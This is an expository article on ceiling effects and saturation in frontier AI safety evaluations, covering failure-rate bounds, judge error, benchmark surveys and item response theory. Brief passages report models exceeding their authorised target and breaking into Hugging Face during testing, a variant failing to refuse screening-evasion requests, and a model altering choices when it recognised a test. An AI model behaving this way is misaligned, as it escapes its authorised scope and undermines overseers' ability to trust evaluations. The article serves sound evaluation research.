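# Ceiling effects and adaptive item selection in frontier safety evaluations

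## What a safety test score says and what a ceiling hides

Before an AI company releases a new model, it runs safety evaluations, which are sets of questions, prompts and tasks that test whether the model can do something dangerous and how it behaves when someone asks it to. Frontier models, the most capable ones, now score at or near the maximum on many of these tests. This creates a ceiling effect, in which scores are too close to the maximum to show real differences between test-takers. Educational testing has two tools for this problem. Item response theory predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question, and adaptive testing uses the answers so far to choose the next question. Whether either tool can help a safety evaluation depends on what the evaluation's score measures and what a reader wants to learn from it.

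### From item to score

A safety benchmark starts with a pool of items, each a question, prompt or task that the evaluator scores as passed or failed. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tested 24 language models on five existing item sets. The smallest has 100 plainly unsafe prompts, another has 321 prompts for testing jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards, and a third has 450 safe and unsafe requests. Of the two largest, one has 38,961 attacks from human and model-assisted testers, and the other has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. The multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but free-text responses do not, so a language model rates each response in the other four sets. The judge is the person, program or model that does the scoring.

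The industry consortium MLCommons runs a longer version of the same pipeline. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) start with 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime or self-harm. They send the model each prompt unchanged and again in jailbreak form. A group of language models then judges every response against a written standard, and the researchers check those verdicts against human labels. They average the verdicts into a rate for each model and hazard, then convert the rates into grades.

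Averaging discards a lot of information, including how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary by chance. Models sample their words, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. If a prompt fails one time in twenty, a test that tries it only once or a few times will usually record a pass. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that tests with so few responses per prompt underestimate the risk of failure in operation.

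### Two kinds of test, two kinds of ceiling

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while behaviour tests measure what it does, such as refusing a harmful request. A high score signals safety on a behaviour test but may signal danger on a capability test. Developers report the two separately. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts behaviour tests in a chapter on "Model Safety" and capability assessments in one on "Preparedness".

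A model can score high on capability and low on refusal. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model that used the same checkpoint with different safeguards. The model remained highly capable on SecureBio's biology benchmarks. On a separate benchmark of requests for help with evading screening, an early variant with its external filters off rarely refused. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The refusal score rose from near the floor to the ceiling, but that doesn't show that the model knew any less biology.

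When a model reaches the ceiling of a test for a dangerous ability, the developer can no longer use that test to rule the ability out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives an example. Anthropic tested whether a version trained without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. That version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the evaluation "appears saturated". A low score would have given some reassurance, but after a top score on a saturated test, the developer has to build a harder test or assume that the model has the ability.

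A score at the ceiling of a behaviour test makes a model look safe but leaves its remaining failure rate unknown. In the same document, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single-message child-safety requests, and three earlier Claude models scored 100%. Anthropic prints an error bar of 0.15 points beside the first figure and none beside the perfect ones. The usual formula for the standard error of a score s on n items, √(s(1 − s)/n), gives zero when every item passes, whether the test has ten items or ten thousand.

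### Three questions for one number

People use a behaviour score to answer three questions that need different evidence: which of two models is safer, how often a model will fail once millions of people use it, and sometimes how bad its worst failure would be.

A safety test can be big enough to put a limit on one model's failure rate but much too small to rank two models. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a model that fails on 1% of prompts and a successor that fails half as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect it less than a quarter of the time. Yet 299 prompts are enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one failure from a model that fails 1% of the time.

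An average safety score hardly reflects how severe the failures are. Anthropic deliberately grades its single-message tests strictly. In one scenario, the model declined to name a drug dose but described how to make an injection safer. Responses like this counted as failures, even though many actively discouraged drug use, and they had the same weight in the average as full compliance with a far worse request. A clean record also reveals little about the worst case. If testers can reproduce a harmful output, the model is capable of producing it, but as Kaur points out, a run of clean results is almost no evidence that it isn't.

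### The arithmetic of a clean sheet

How often a model fails in use is the question where a ceiling does most damage. Take the failure rate p to be the probability of an unsafe response over some stated mix of inputs. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that chance to 5% and solve for p, and the answer is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

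p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the "rule of three". *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to the statisticians Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Medical researchers adopted them to bound the risk of complications that had not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that the standard approximations can fail in such cases because the count is zero.

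| Trials, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 29,500 |
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 10 |

At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 1,000 items is compatible with up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence level, a developer has to run about 300,000 trials without a failure.

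Kaur uses the same arithmetic to defend benchmarks against people who call them worthless, and the defence holds for common failures. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts, so a perfect score is strong evidence that a model fails less often than that. At a failure rate of 0.1% the chance is 59%, and at 0.01% it is 95%.

Ceiling effects also hide differences between models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that is 99.9% reliable with one that is 99.999% reliable. Over a million requests, the first fails 1,000 times and the second 10 times. On a 500-item test, both will score 100% in about six runs out of ten. In most of the other runs, the weaker model will fail one item and score 99.8%, a gap that readers would reasonably attribute to chance. More items would help, but Kim and colleagues calculate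 that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million samples.

These figures all assume independent trials, and benchmark items seldom are independent. Authors write them from templates and paraphrase one another's prompts, so a model that passes one item in a family tends to pass the rest. The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 prompts carry roughly the information of 294, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. (The correction is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly where it matters.)

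Published results often leave out what a reader would need to do any of this. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 recorded harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but as Kaur notes, the card does not give the number of harmful responses among them. Users would care about the rate per response, because responses are what they receive. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits the zeros that developers report and finds similar problems. One developer's zero comes from repeated attempts at a single task, and another's comes from tasks with thirty attempts each. A "0%" reported without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish that the count was zero, since a small rate could have been rounded down.

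### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has been perfect. Suppose instead that it errs 1% of the time in each direction, flagging 1% of safe responses and passing 1% of unsafe ones. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% then gets a measured rate of

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99.9% ≈ 1.1%

and a model that never fails gets 1.0%. On 1,000 items that is eleven flags against ten, when chance alone moves the count by three or so in either direction. Nobody can read a true rate of 0.1% off such a score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula, under which the raw score is unbiased only if the judge is perfect.

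Real judges mislabel well over 1% of responses. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), GPT-4.1, acting as judge, agreed with human annotators on 93.8% of safe-or-unsafe labels. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a smaller judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 mistakes were unsafe responses that it labeled safe. The judges that Maple and colleagues used tended to make the opposite mistake, flagging safe responses as unsafe.

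Adding judges does not establish the true unsafe rate. Three automated judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) gave average unsafe rates of 14%, 17% and 20% on the same benchmark. Even when judges agree, they may all be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no consistent link between agreement and accuracy across 100 harmful behaviours.

There is a correction for known error rates, and it comes from disease screening, where tests also misfire. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. Call the share of safe responses that the judge passes its sensitivity, and the share of unsafe ones that it flags its specificity. Then

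true score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The evaluator must estimate both error rates from human-labelled responses. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels narrow the answer to a range of ten percentage points, which is useful in the middle of the scale but too wide near the top. To estimate a 1% false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, an evaluator would need human labels on about 38,000 safe responses.

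Having people reread every flagged response takes much less work. On a 1,000-item test with a 1% false alarm rate, they would reread about a dozen responses and remove the false alarms. They wouldn't catch the failures the judge missed, but those distort the result less. If the judge misses one unsafe response in six, finding no failures in 1,000 items supports an upper bound of 0.36% on the failure rate instead of 0.30%. This assumes that the judge spots unusual failures as reliably as ordinary ones, and a model near the ceiling may have mostly unusual ones left.

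### Whether the items resemble real use

An upper bound on a model's failure rate holds only for the mix of inputs used to measure it. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that fails on only one kind of request, which the test almost never includes but users make all the time. The test finds no failures, but the model fails constantly for users. Without an assumption linking test prompts to real ones, a test with no failures puts no limit on how often the model fails in use.

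The prompts in at least two popular benchmarks bear little resemblance to ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, the 321-prompt jailbreak set in *HELM Safety*, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is unsurprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. A set of hostile prompts may well overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. It could also understate how often the model fails against determined attackers, but Kaur's comparison can't settle this because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

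Scores also depend on the form of the conversation. The Claude models that scored 99.90% to 100% on single child-safety requests behaved appropriately in only 84% to 89% of longer conversations, in which a simulated user steered gradually toward harm. The two sets of scores don't measure the same thing, because Anthropic grades the longer conversations by a different rubric and a long exchange gives a model more chances to slip. Fable 5.1's score on the longer conversations rose from 84% to 100% with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product. Outside developers who build on the bare model don't get that prompt, so the 100% score doesn't apply to them.

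## How common saturation is in benchmarks and release documents

Near-perfect scores are common across AI benchmarks of all kinds. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that 29 could barely distinguish between the best models. They took their candidates from highly cited papers and from 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers published between 2022 and 2025, then added benchmarks of kinds that were scarce in the sample, such as multilingual ones.

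In their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores cluster well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and they may spread out again when a better kind of model appears.

### How the index works

The survey's saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in that gap. Akhtar and colleagues calculate both from the two models' scores, s₁ and s₅, and the number of items, n:

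standard error of the gap = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

index = exp( −(gap / standard error)² )

The index runs from 0 to 1, with 0.7 or more counted as high and 0.9 or more as very high. A benchmark reaches 0.7 only if the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 29 benchmarks, 14 scored very high.

This criterion is easier to meet than it sounds because its standard errors are unusually large. The formula divides by √n, where n is the number of items, while the ordinary one divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the biggest would otherwise look unsaturated just because of their size. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 10,000-item benchmark and the fifth scores 93%. The index treats the benchmark as if it had 100 items and comes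 to 0.70, which is just high enough to count. With the ordinary formula, the same gap is about six standard errors and the index is practically zero.

When Akhtar and colleagues reran the survey with the ordinary formula, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The survey is therefore more reliable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

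The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to perfect, which is half of the definition of saturation. It takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models bunched at 40% get a high value, just as five bunched at 99% do. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated far below a perfect score.

### What goes with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues looked at 14 properties that might explain why some benchmarks saturate and others don't, including age, size, languages, answer format, who wrote the items and whether the test data are public.

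Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with a high or very high index was 42.9% among benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% among those over five. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but when Akhtar and colleagues put the properties into one regression, age and size had the most consistent effects. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so gets a lower index even if the models' scores are the same.

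Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. But the crowdsourced ones are generally older, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that age may explain some of the difference. They cite ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as one benchmark that had lasted. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of that test. Expert writing may delay saturation, but evidently not for long once models improve quickly.

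Keeping the test data private made no visible difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers who optimise for a familiar kind of test will close the gaps between models even if they never see the questions. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the survey could have missed any benefit that wasn't very large. The survey also found no meaningful difference between the 28 benchmarks that use closed formats, such as multiple choice, and the 31 that ask for free text. This comparison is stronger because the two groups are similar in size.

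Most of these benchmarks test general capabilities such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and handling long documents, so the survey doesn't show what share of safety tests are saturated. Its results probably apply best to tests of dangerous capabilities, because a multiple-choice exam in virology is built much like one in chemistry and general progress raises scores on both. They apply less well to behaviour tests, because developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, and a behaviour test can therefore reach its ceiling with the first model that takes it.

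In slides for the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that laws and standards that name particular benchmarks may be especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update the list as fast as the benchmarks saturate. They consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, since it makes an open question about a model's capabilities look settled.

### Behaviour tests in release documents

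The best evidence of saturation in safety tests comes from the system cards that developers publish with their models. OpenAI used to measure disallowed content, such as hate speech or instructions for violence, with a set of "Standard" evaluations. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes these as "relatively saturated" and says the company introduced a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, to keep measuring progress. OpenAI built the new set around cases that its existing models had handled badly, using conversations representative of difficult real use. It warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic, and how well they predict behaviour in real use is a separate question.

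The harder prompts did lower the scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the new model's scores range from 0.703 to 0.957, where 1 means that no response broke the rules. OpenAI compares them with the scores of the previous model, GPT-5.3 Instant, and marks which changes are statistically significant:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
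| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | Yes |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | No |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | No |

A fall of nearly eight points on hate could be chance, which suggests that some categories contain few prompts. The extremism category may have only 53. Four successive models scored 1.000, 0.981, 1.000 and 0.943 on it, which matches zero, one, zero and three failures out of 53. A set of 106 prompts would also fit, but the last change would then be from zero failures to six, which OpenAI's test would normally flag as significant. If there are 53 prompts with one scored response each, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.5% on prompts of that kind. Harder prompts gave OpenAI room to see a model get better or worse, but it would need more of them to detect a change of a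 few points.

Some replacement tests have saturated quickly too. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, partly because earlier tests in these areas had saturated. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant score 1.000 on the mental health conversations, and the new model scores 0.999. The other two kinds of conversation still leave some room for improvement, with scores of 0.913 on self-harm and 0.963 on emotional reliance.

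In September, OpenAI reported a test that saturated even faster. It built the test after its models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing, an incident Axios described in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The test clearly separated those two models, but because a score can't go below 0%, it can't show whether any later model is safer than GPT-6 Astra.

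Anthropic has also had to make its behaviour tests harder. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on a set of plainly harmful requests. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* called that evaluation saturated and argued that "the real test" was now how often the model refuses harmless requests. It refused 0.23% of them. Anthropic added harder sets of both harmful and harmless requests for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, because the older measures "were nearing saturation".

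### Capability tests in release documents

The February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 also shows how a company decides on a release when its capability tests are saturated. Anthropic assigned each model an AI Safety Level, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. For automated AI research, it had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out the need for level 4. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. Anthropic still ruled out level 4 and released the model under level 3, based mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of its own employees.

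Anthropic acknowledged the weakness of this evidence. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the level 4 standard, for each future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". It also expected to rely more on expert judgment when assessing AI research ability, as it already did for other risks. In biology, for example, it supplemented automated tests with trials involving human participants and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help.

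The problem was worse in its cyber tests. Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 tries at each, and 66% of another set, CyberGym, with one try. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the card, reports that Anthropic called all its current cyber benchmarks saturated and concluded that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". A score of 66% leaves plenty of room for improvement, so developers sometimes use "saturated" more loosely than Akhtar and colleagues do.

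The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model at level 3 but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down and "vibes" had replaced formal tests. He added that every other developer's system was worse.

The version of Anthropic's safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of a later system card. Anthropic had also replaced its cyber tests by September, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1. The capability tests in the cyber chapter of that model's system card are ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, none of which headed a section of the cyber chapter for Opus 4.6 seven months earlier. Also in September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench.

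For biology, Anthropic now relies heavily on exercises with human participants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involved rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier model Opus 5.5. However, no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

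A measure in working days has no maximum, so it can't saturate the way a percentage can. But it depends on graders' estimates and a small number of participants, and it also needs a threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of Anthropic's next biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have crossed it.

OpenAI now rates its best model, GPT-6.2 Astra (also released in November), as a Critical risk for cybersecurity and a High risk, the lower of the two levels, for both biology and AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Once a company accepts that a model has an ability, it matters less that a test can no longer rule the ability out, and tests of the safeguards matter more. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that inform each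 rating from "additional informational assessments".

Some capability tests still left room for higher scores in 2026. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports results on 108 open-ended questions about flawed laboratory protocols. Every model in the comparison scored below the expert baseline of 54%, which OpenAI derived from 19 PhD scientists. But on a set of virology questions, every model beat the median expert's 22.1%. That alone doesn't mean the virology test is saturated, since models can outscore experts and still differ from one another.

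### Outgrown cyber tests

Outside testers also report saturation in cyber benchmarks. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), Axios quoted David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, calling public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin had reached that view by the end of 2025. With extra training and human expertise, its AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it has a commercial reason to criticize these benchmarks, but the developers' own scores also suggest saturation.

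Slater thinks the benchmarks test only the most basic skills and that the field is "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. He did not conclude that these models could break into anything. In most older tests, a model attempts a staged hacking challenge or tries to rediscover a flaw that someone has already fixed. Newer tests resemble an attack more closely. In June, the testing lab Irregular released a benchmark that measures whether a model can run its own code on a remote machine, gain privileges it should not have and reach a restricted network.

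Writing harder items can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 100 flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million for the flaws alone.

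Models may also score high because they were trained on the test. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, raised this possibility about benchmarks on which every model scores 95%. If he is right, some ceilings would disappear on new items of the same difficulty.

### Right once and right every time

A stricter scoring rule can sometimes reveal differences that a ceiling hides. For example, an evaluator can run each prompt several times and count it as passed only if every response is safe. Suppose one model responds unsafely to each prompt 1% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, independently on each try. They would score 99% and 99.9% on single tries, but about 90% and 99% if all ten of ten responses had to be safe. The gap would grow from less than one point to more than eight.

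The stricter rule helps only if a model's failures are scattered across prompts. A model that always fails the same few prompts and never fails the others gets the same score under both rules. The stricter rule also wouldn't help with much rarer failures, since a model that fails once in 100,000 tries would still score 99.99%.

### What developers leave out

System cards don't show what share of safety tests are saturated, because developers choose which tests to run, which results to publish and when to retire a test. When a company calls its own test saturated, the claim is fairly credible because the company is admitting a weakness. If a card doesn't mention saturation, the tests may still be able to measure improvement, or the company may not have checked.

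Retiring a test also ends a series of results. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reported substantially worse results on two of its tests of how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning. After reading individual cases, its staff concluded that much of the drop probably came from faulty grading, and OpenAI announced that it would leave both tests out of future cards until it had fixed them. This is a reasonable way to treat a bad test, and OpenAI explained it openly, but readers of the next card can't see whether the decline continued. Even a routine switch to harder prompts interrupts the series unless something links the old scale to the new one.

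Companies can also publish a result without the information needed to interpret it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, looks at Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which uses AI systems to probe the model's behaviour. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much safer or less safe this made the model's behaviour, so readers don't know how far to adjust the scores.

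Outside testers can check some of this, but only on the developers' terms. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, including the missing refusals that OpenAI then fixed. It submitted its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

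## Item response theory and the information in a test

When a behaviour test saturates, a developer can replace it with harder prompts, as OpenAI did. Scores then fall, but the percentages alone don't show whether the new model is worse or the new prompts are harder. Educational testers have the same problem with exams. Lord's *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952) showed that the relation between a test score and the ability it measures depends on how difficult the items are and how strongly they correlate with one another. To address this, item response theory (IRT) gives the test-taker and each item separate numbers and predicts every answer from both.

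Lord, of the Educational Testing Service, described a model with two properties per item. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler one in 1960, and Birnbaum added a third property in 1968 to allow for guessing. Van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, calls this family by far the most frequently used for answers with only two outcomes, such as right and wrong. Lord also wrote computer programs to put the theory into practice, and B.D. Wright of the University of Chicago introduced practitioners to Rasch's work, according to *The Basics of Item Response Theory*.

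### The curve for one item

Lord's version, in its modern form, is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by exp(a), so a larger a makes the curve steeper. With a = 1.5, the chance of passing is 50% at the item's difficulty, 82% one unit above it, 95% two units above and 99.75% four units above. (Some authors put a constant of about 1.7 in front of a, which makes their values smaller by that factor. Van der Linden considers the habit a relic.)

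On a behaviour test, a pass is a safe response, so "ability" means the tendency to answer safely. A difficult item is a prompt that only the safest models usually pass.

Given a set of answers, the most likely ability is the value of θ at which the weighted sum of passes equals the weighted sum the curves predict, where each item's weight is its discrimination. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discriminations, as *Position* (2025) points out.

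Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted the 2PL to records of more than 6,500 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When they plotted ability against average score for high school government and politics, the points formed separate bands. Most of the models in the upper band were derived from Mistral's models. Weighting the scores by item discrimination brought the bands nearly together, but Takayama and Shimizu note that this follows from the estimating equation and doesn't show that the model families behave alike. An ability estimate is a different quantity from a score, not just a more precise version of it.

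### Guesses and slips

The other common versions come from one longer formula:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new terms are a floor, c, and a ceiling, d. The 2PL sets them to 0 and 1.

The one-parameter model does the same and also gives every item the same discrimination, so only the number of passes matters. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, rejected this model for all eight safety benchmarks they studied, because discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each. The one-parameter model still scored better on seven of the eight under one standard criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute that to the size of the penalty, but it's also a sign of how little data they had for each parameter.

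The three-parameter model estimates the floor, which represents guessing. On a question with four options, even a test-taker with no relevant ability might pass about a quarter of the time, though van der Linden reports that real floors tend to be slightly lower. The floor therefore matters for multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, but it is hard to estimate. Wainer (1981) found in *Some Standard Errors in Item Response Theory IRT* that trying to estimate it can "wreak havoc" with the accuracy of the difficulty estimates. Free-text tests can also have a floor if a lenient judge passes some unsafe responses. By one common measure of fit, the three-parameter model improved on the 2PL for only one of the eight safety benchmarks, HarmBench, where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect lenient judging.

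The four-parameter model also estimates the ceiling, which can be below 100% because even very able test-takers sometimes slip. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, tried it on four data sets. It raised the likelihood in only two of them and generally left the students' ability estimates unchanged. Van der Linden writes that the model "just has not made it".

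Safety evaluators need to measure the occasional failures that an examiner could ignore in a strong student. Under the 2PL, the probability of failing an item approaches zero as ability rises. Under the four-parameter model, it never drops below 1 − d, so if d is 0.999, even the safest possible AI model fails that prompt once in a thousand tries on average.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the four-parameter model didn't improve the fit on any of the eight benchmarks, but their fitting procedure failed on several of them, ending at a lower likelihood than the three-parameter fit, which can't happen at a true optimum. They also had only one response per item from each of about 170 models, far too few to detect a slip rate of one in a thousand on a single prompt. Their result is a reason to use the 2PL on such data but isn't evidence that models don't slip.

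### Estimating abilities and items together

Calibration starts from a table with a row for each language model, a column for each item and a pass or fail in each cell. The evaluator knows neither the models' abilities nor the items' properties, but has enough results for each model and item to use estimates of one to refine the other. The joint method starts with rough values for the item properties, finds the abilities that make the table most probable, then holds those abilities fixed while it refits the items. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change. The marginal method, also standard, assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a bell curve, and fits the items by averaging over it. The evaluator then estimates each model's ability with the item properties held fixed.

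Neither method can determine the zero point or the unit of the scale. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while shrinking the discriminations to match. Evaluators usually fix both by giving the abilities in a reference group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 2 then means two standard deviations above that group's average. If someone added unsafe models to the group and recalibrated, the other models' abilities would rise without any change in their behaviour.

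Once the scale is fixed, models that answered different items can be compared on it. A developer who kept some old prompts in each new test could use them to link the old and new scales, and so continue the series of results when the prompts change.

The main practical problem is finding enough test-takers. In simulations with 25 to 1,000 language models, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in the item properties shrank with the square root of the number of models, while the error in the abilities shrank with the square root of the number of items. Halving the error in the item difficulties therefore takes four times as many models. Benchmark creators can write more items, but they can't easily find more models, and querying the same model again reduces noise without adding a test-taker.

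Most benchmarks have results from few models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter, lists 84 benchmarks, 69 of them with full tables of how each model did on each item. The Cybench table covers 8 models and 40 tasks, and the table for the social bias questions used in *HELM Safety* covers 7 models and 58,492 questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and that faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

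Evaluators can get more information from a small group of models by recording the probability each model assigns to the correct option, instead of only a pass or fail. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with these probabilities to 100 models with pass-or-fail answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with pass-or-fail answers. But some companies don't expose these probabilities, which also aren't directly available when a model reasons at length before answering.

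### What a prior does

A prior is an assumption, made before looking at the answers, about which values are plausible. Calibration with few models needs priors because some items have no sensible best fit without them. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the likelihood keeps rising as the item's discrimination goes to infinity. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as priors for abilities and difficulties. Its prior for discriminations allows only positive values and has a median of 1.

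Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much priors help by splitting their language models into two random halves and fitting the 2PL to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the same items' discrimination in the other. Without priors, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, compared with 68% and 76% with priors. The rest was estimation error, because selecting the highest of hundreds of noisy estimates favors items whose discrimination was overestimated.

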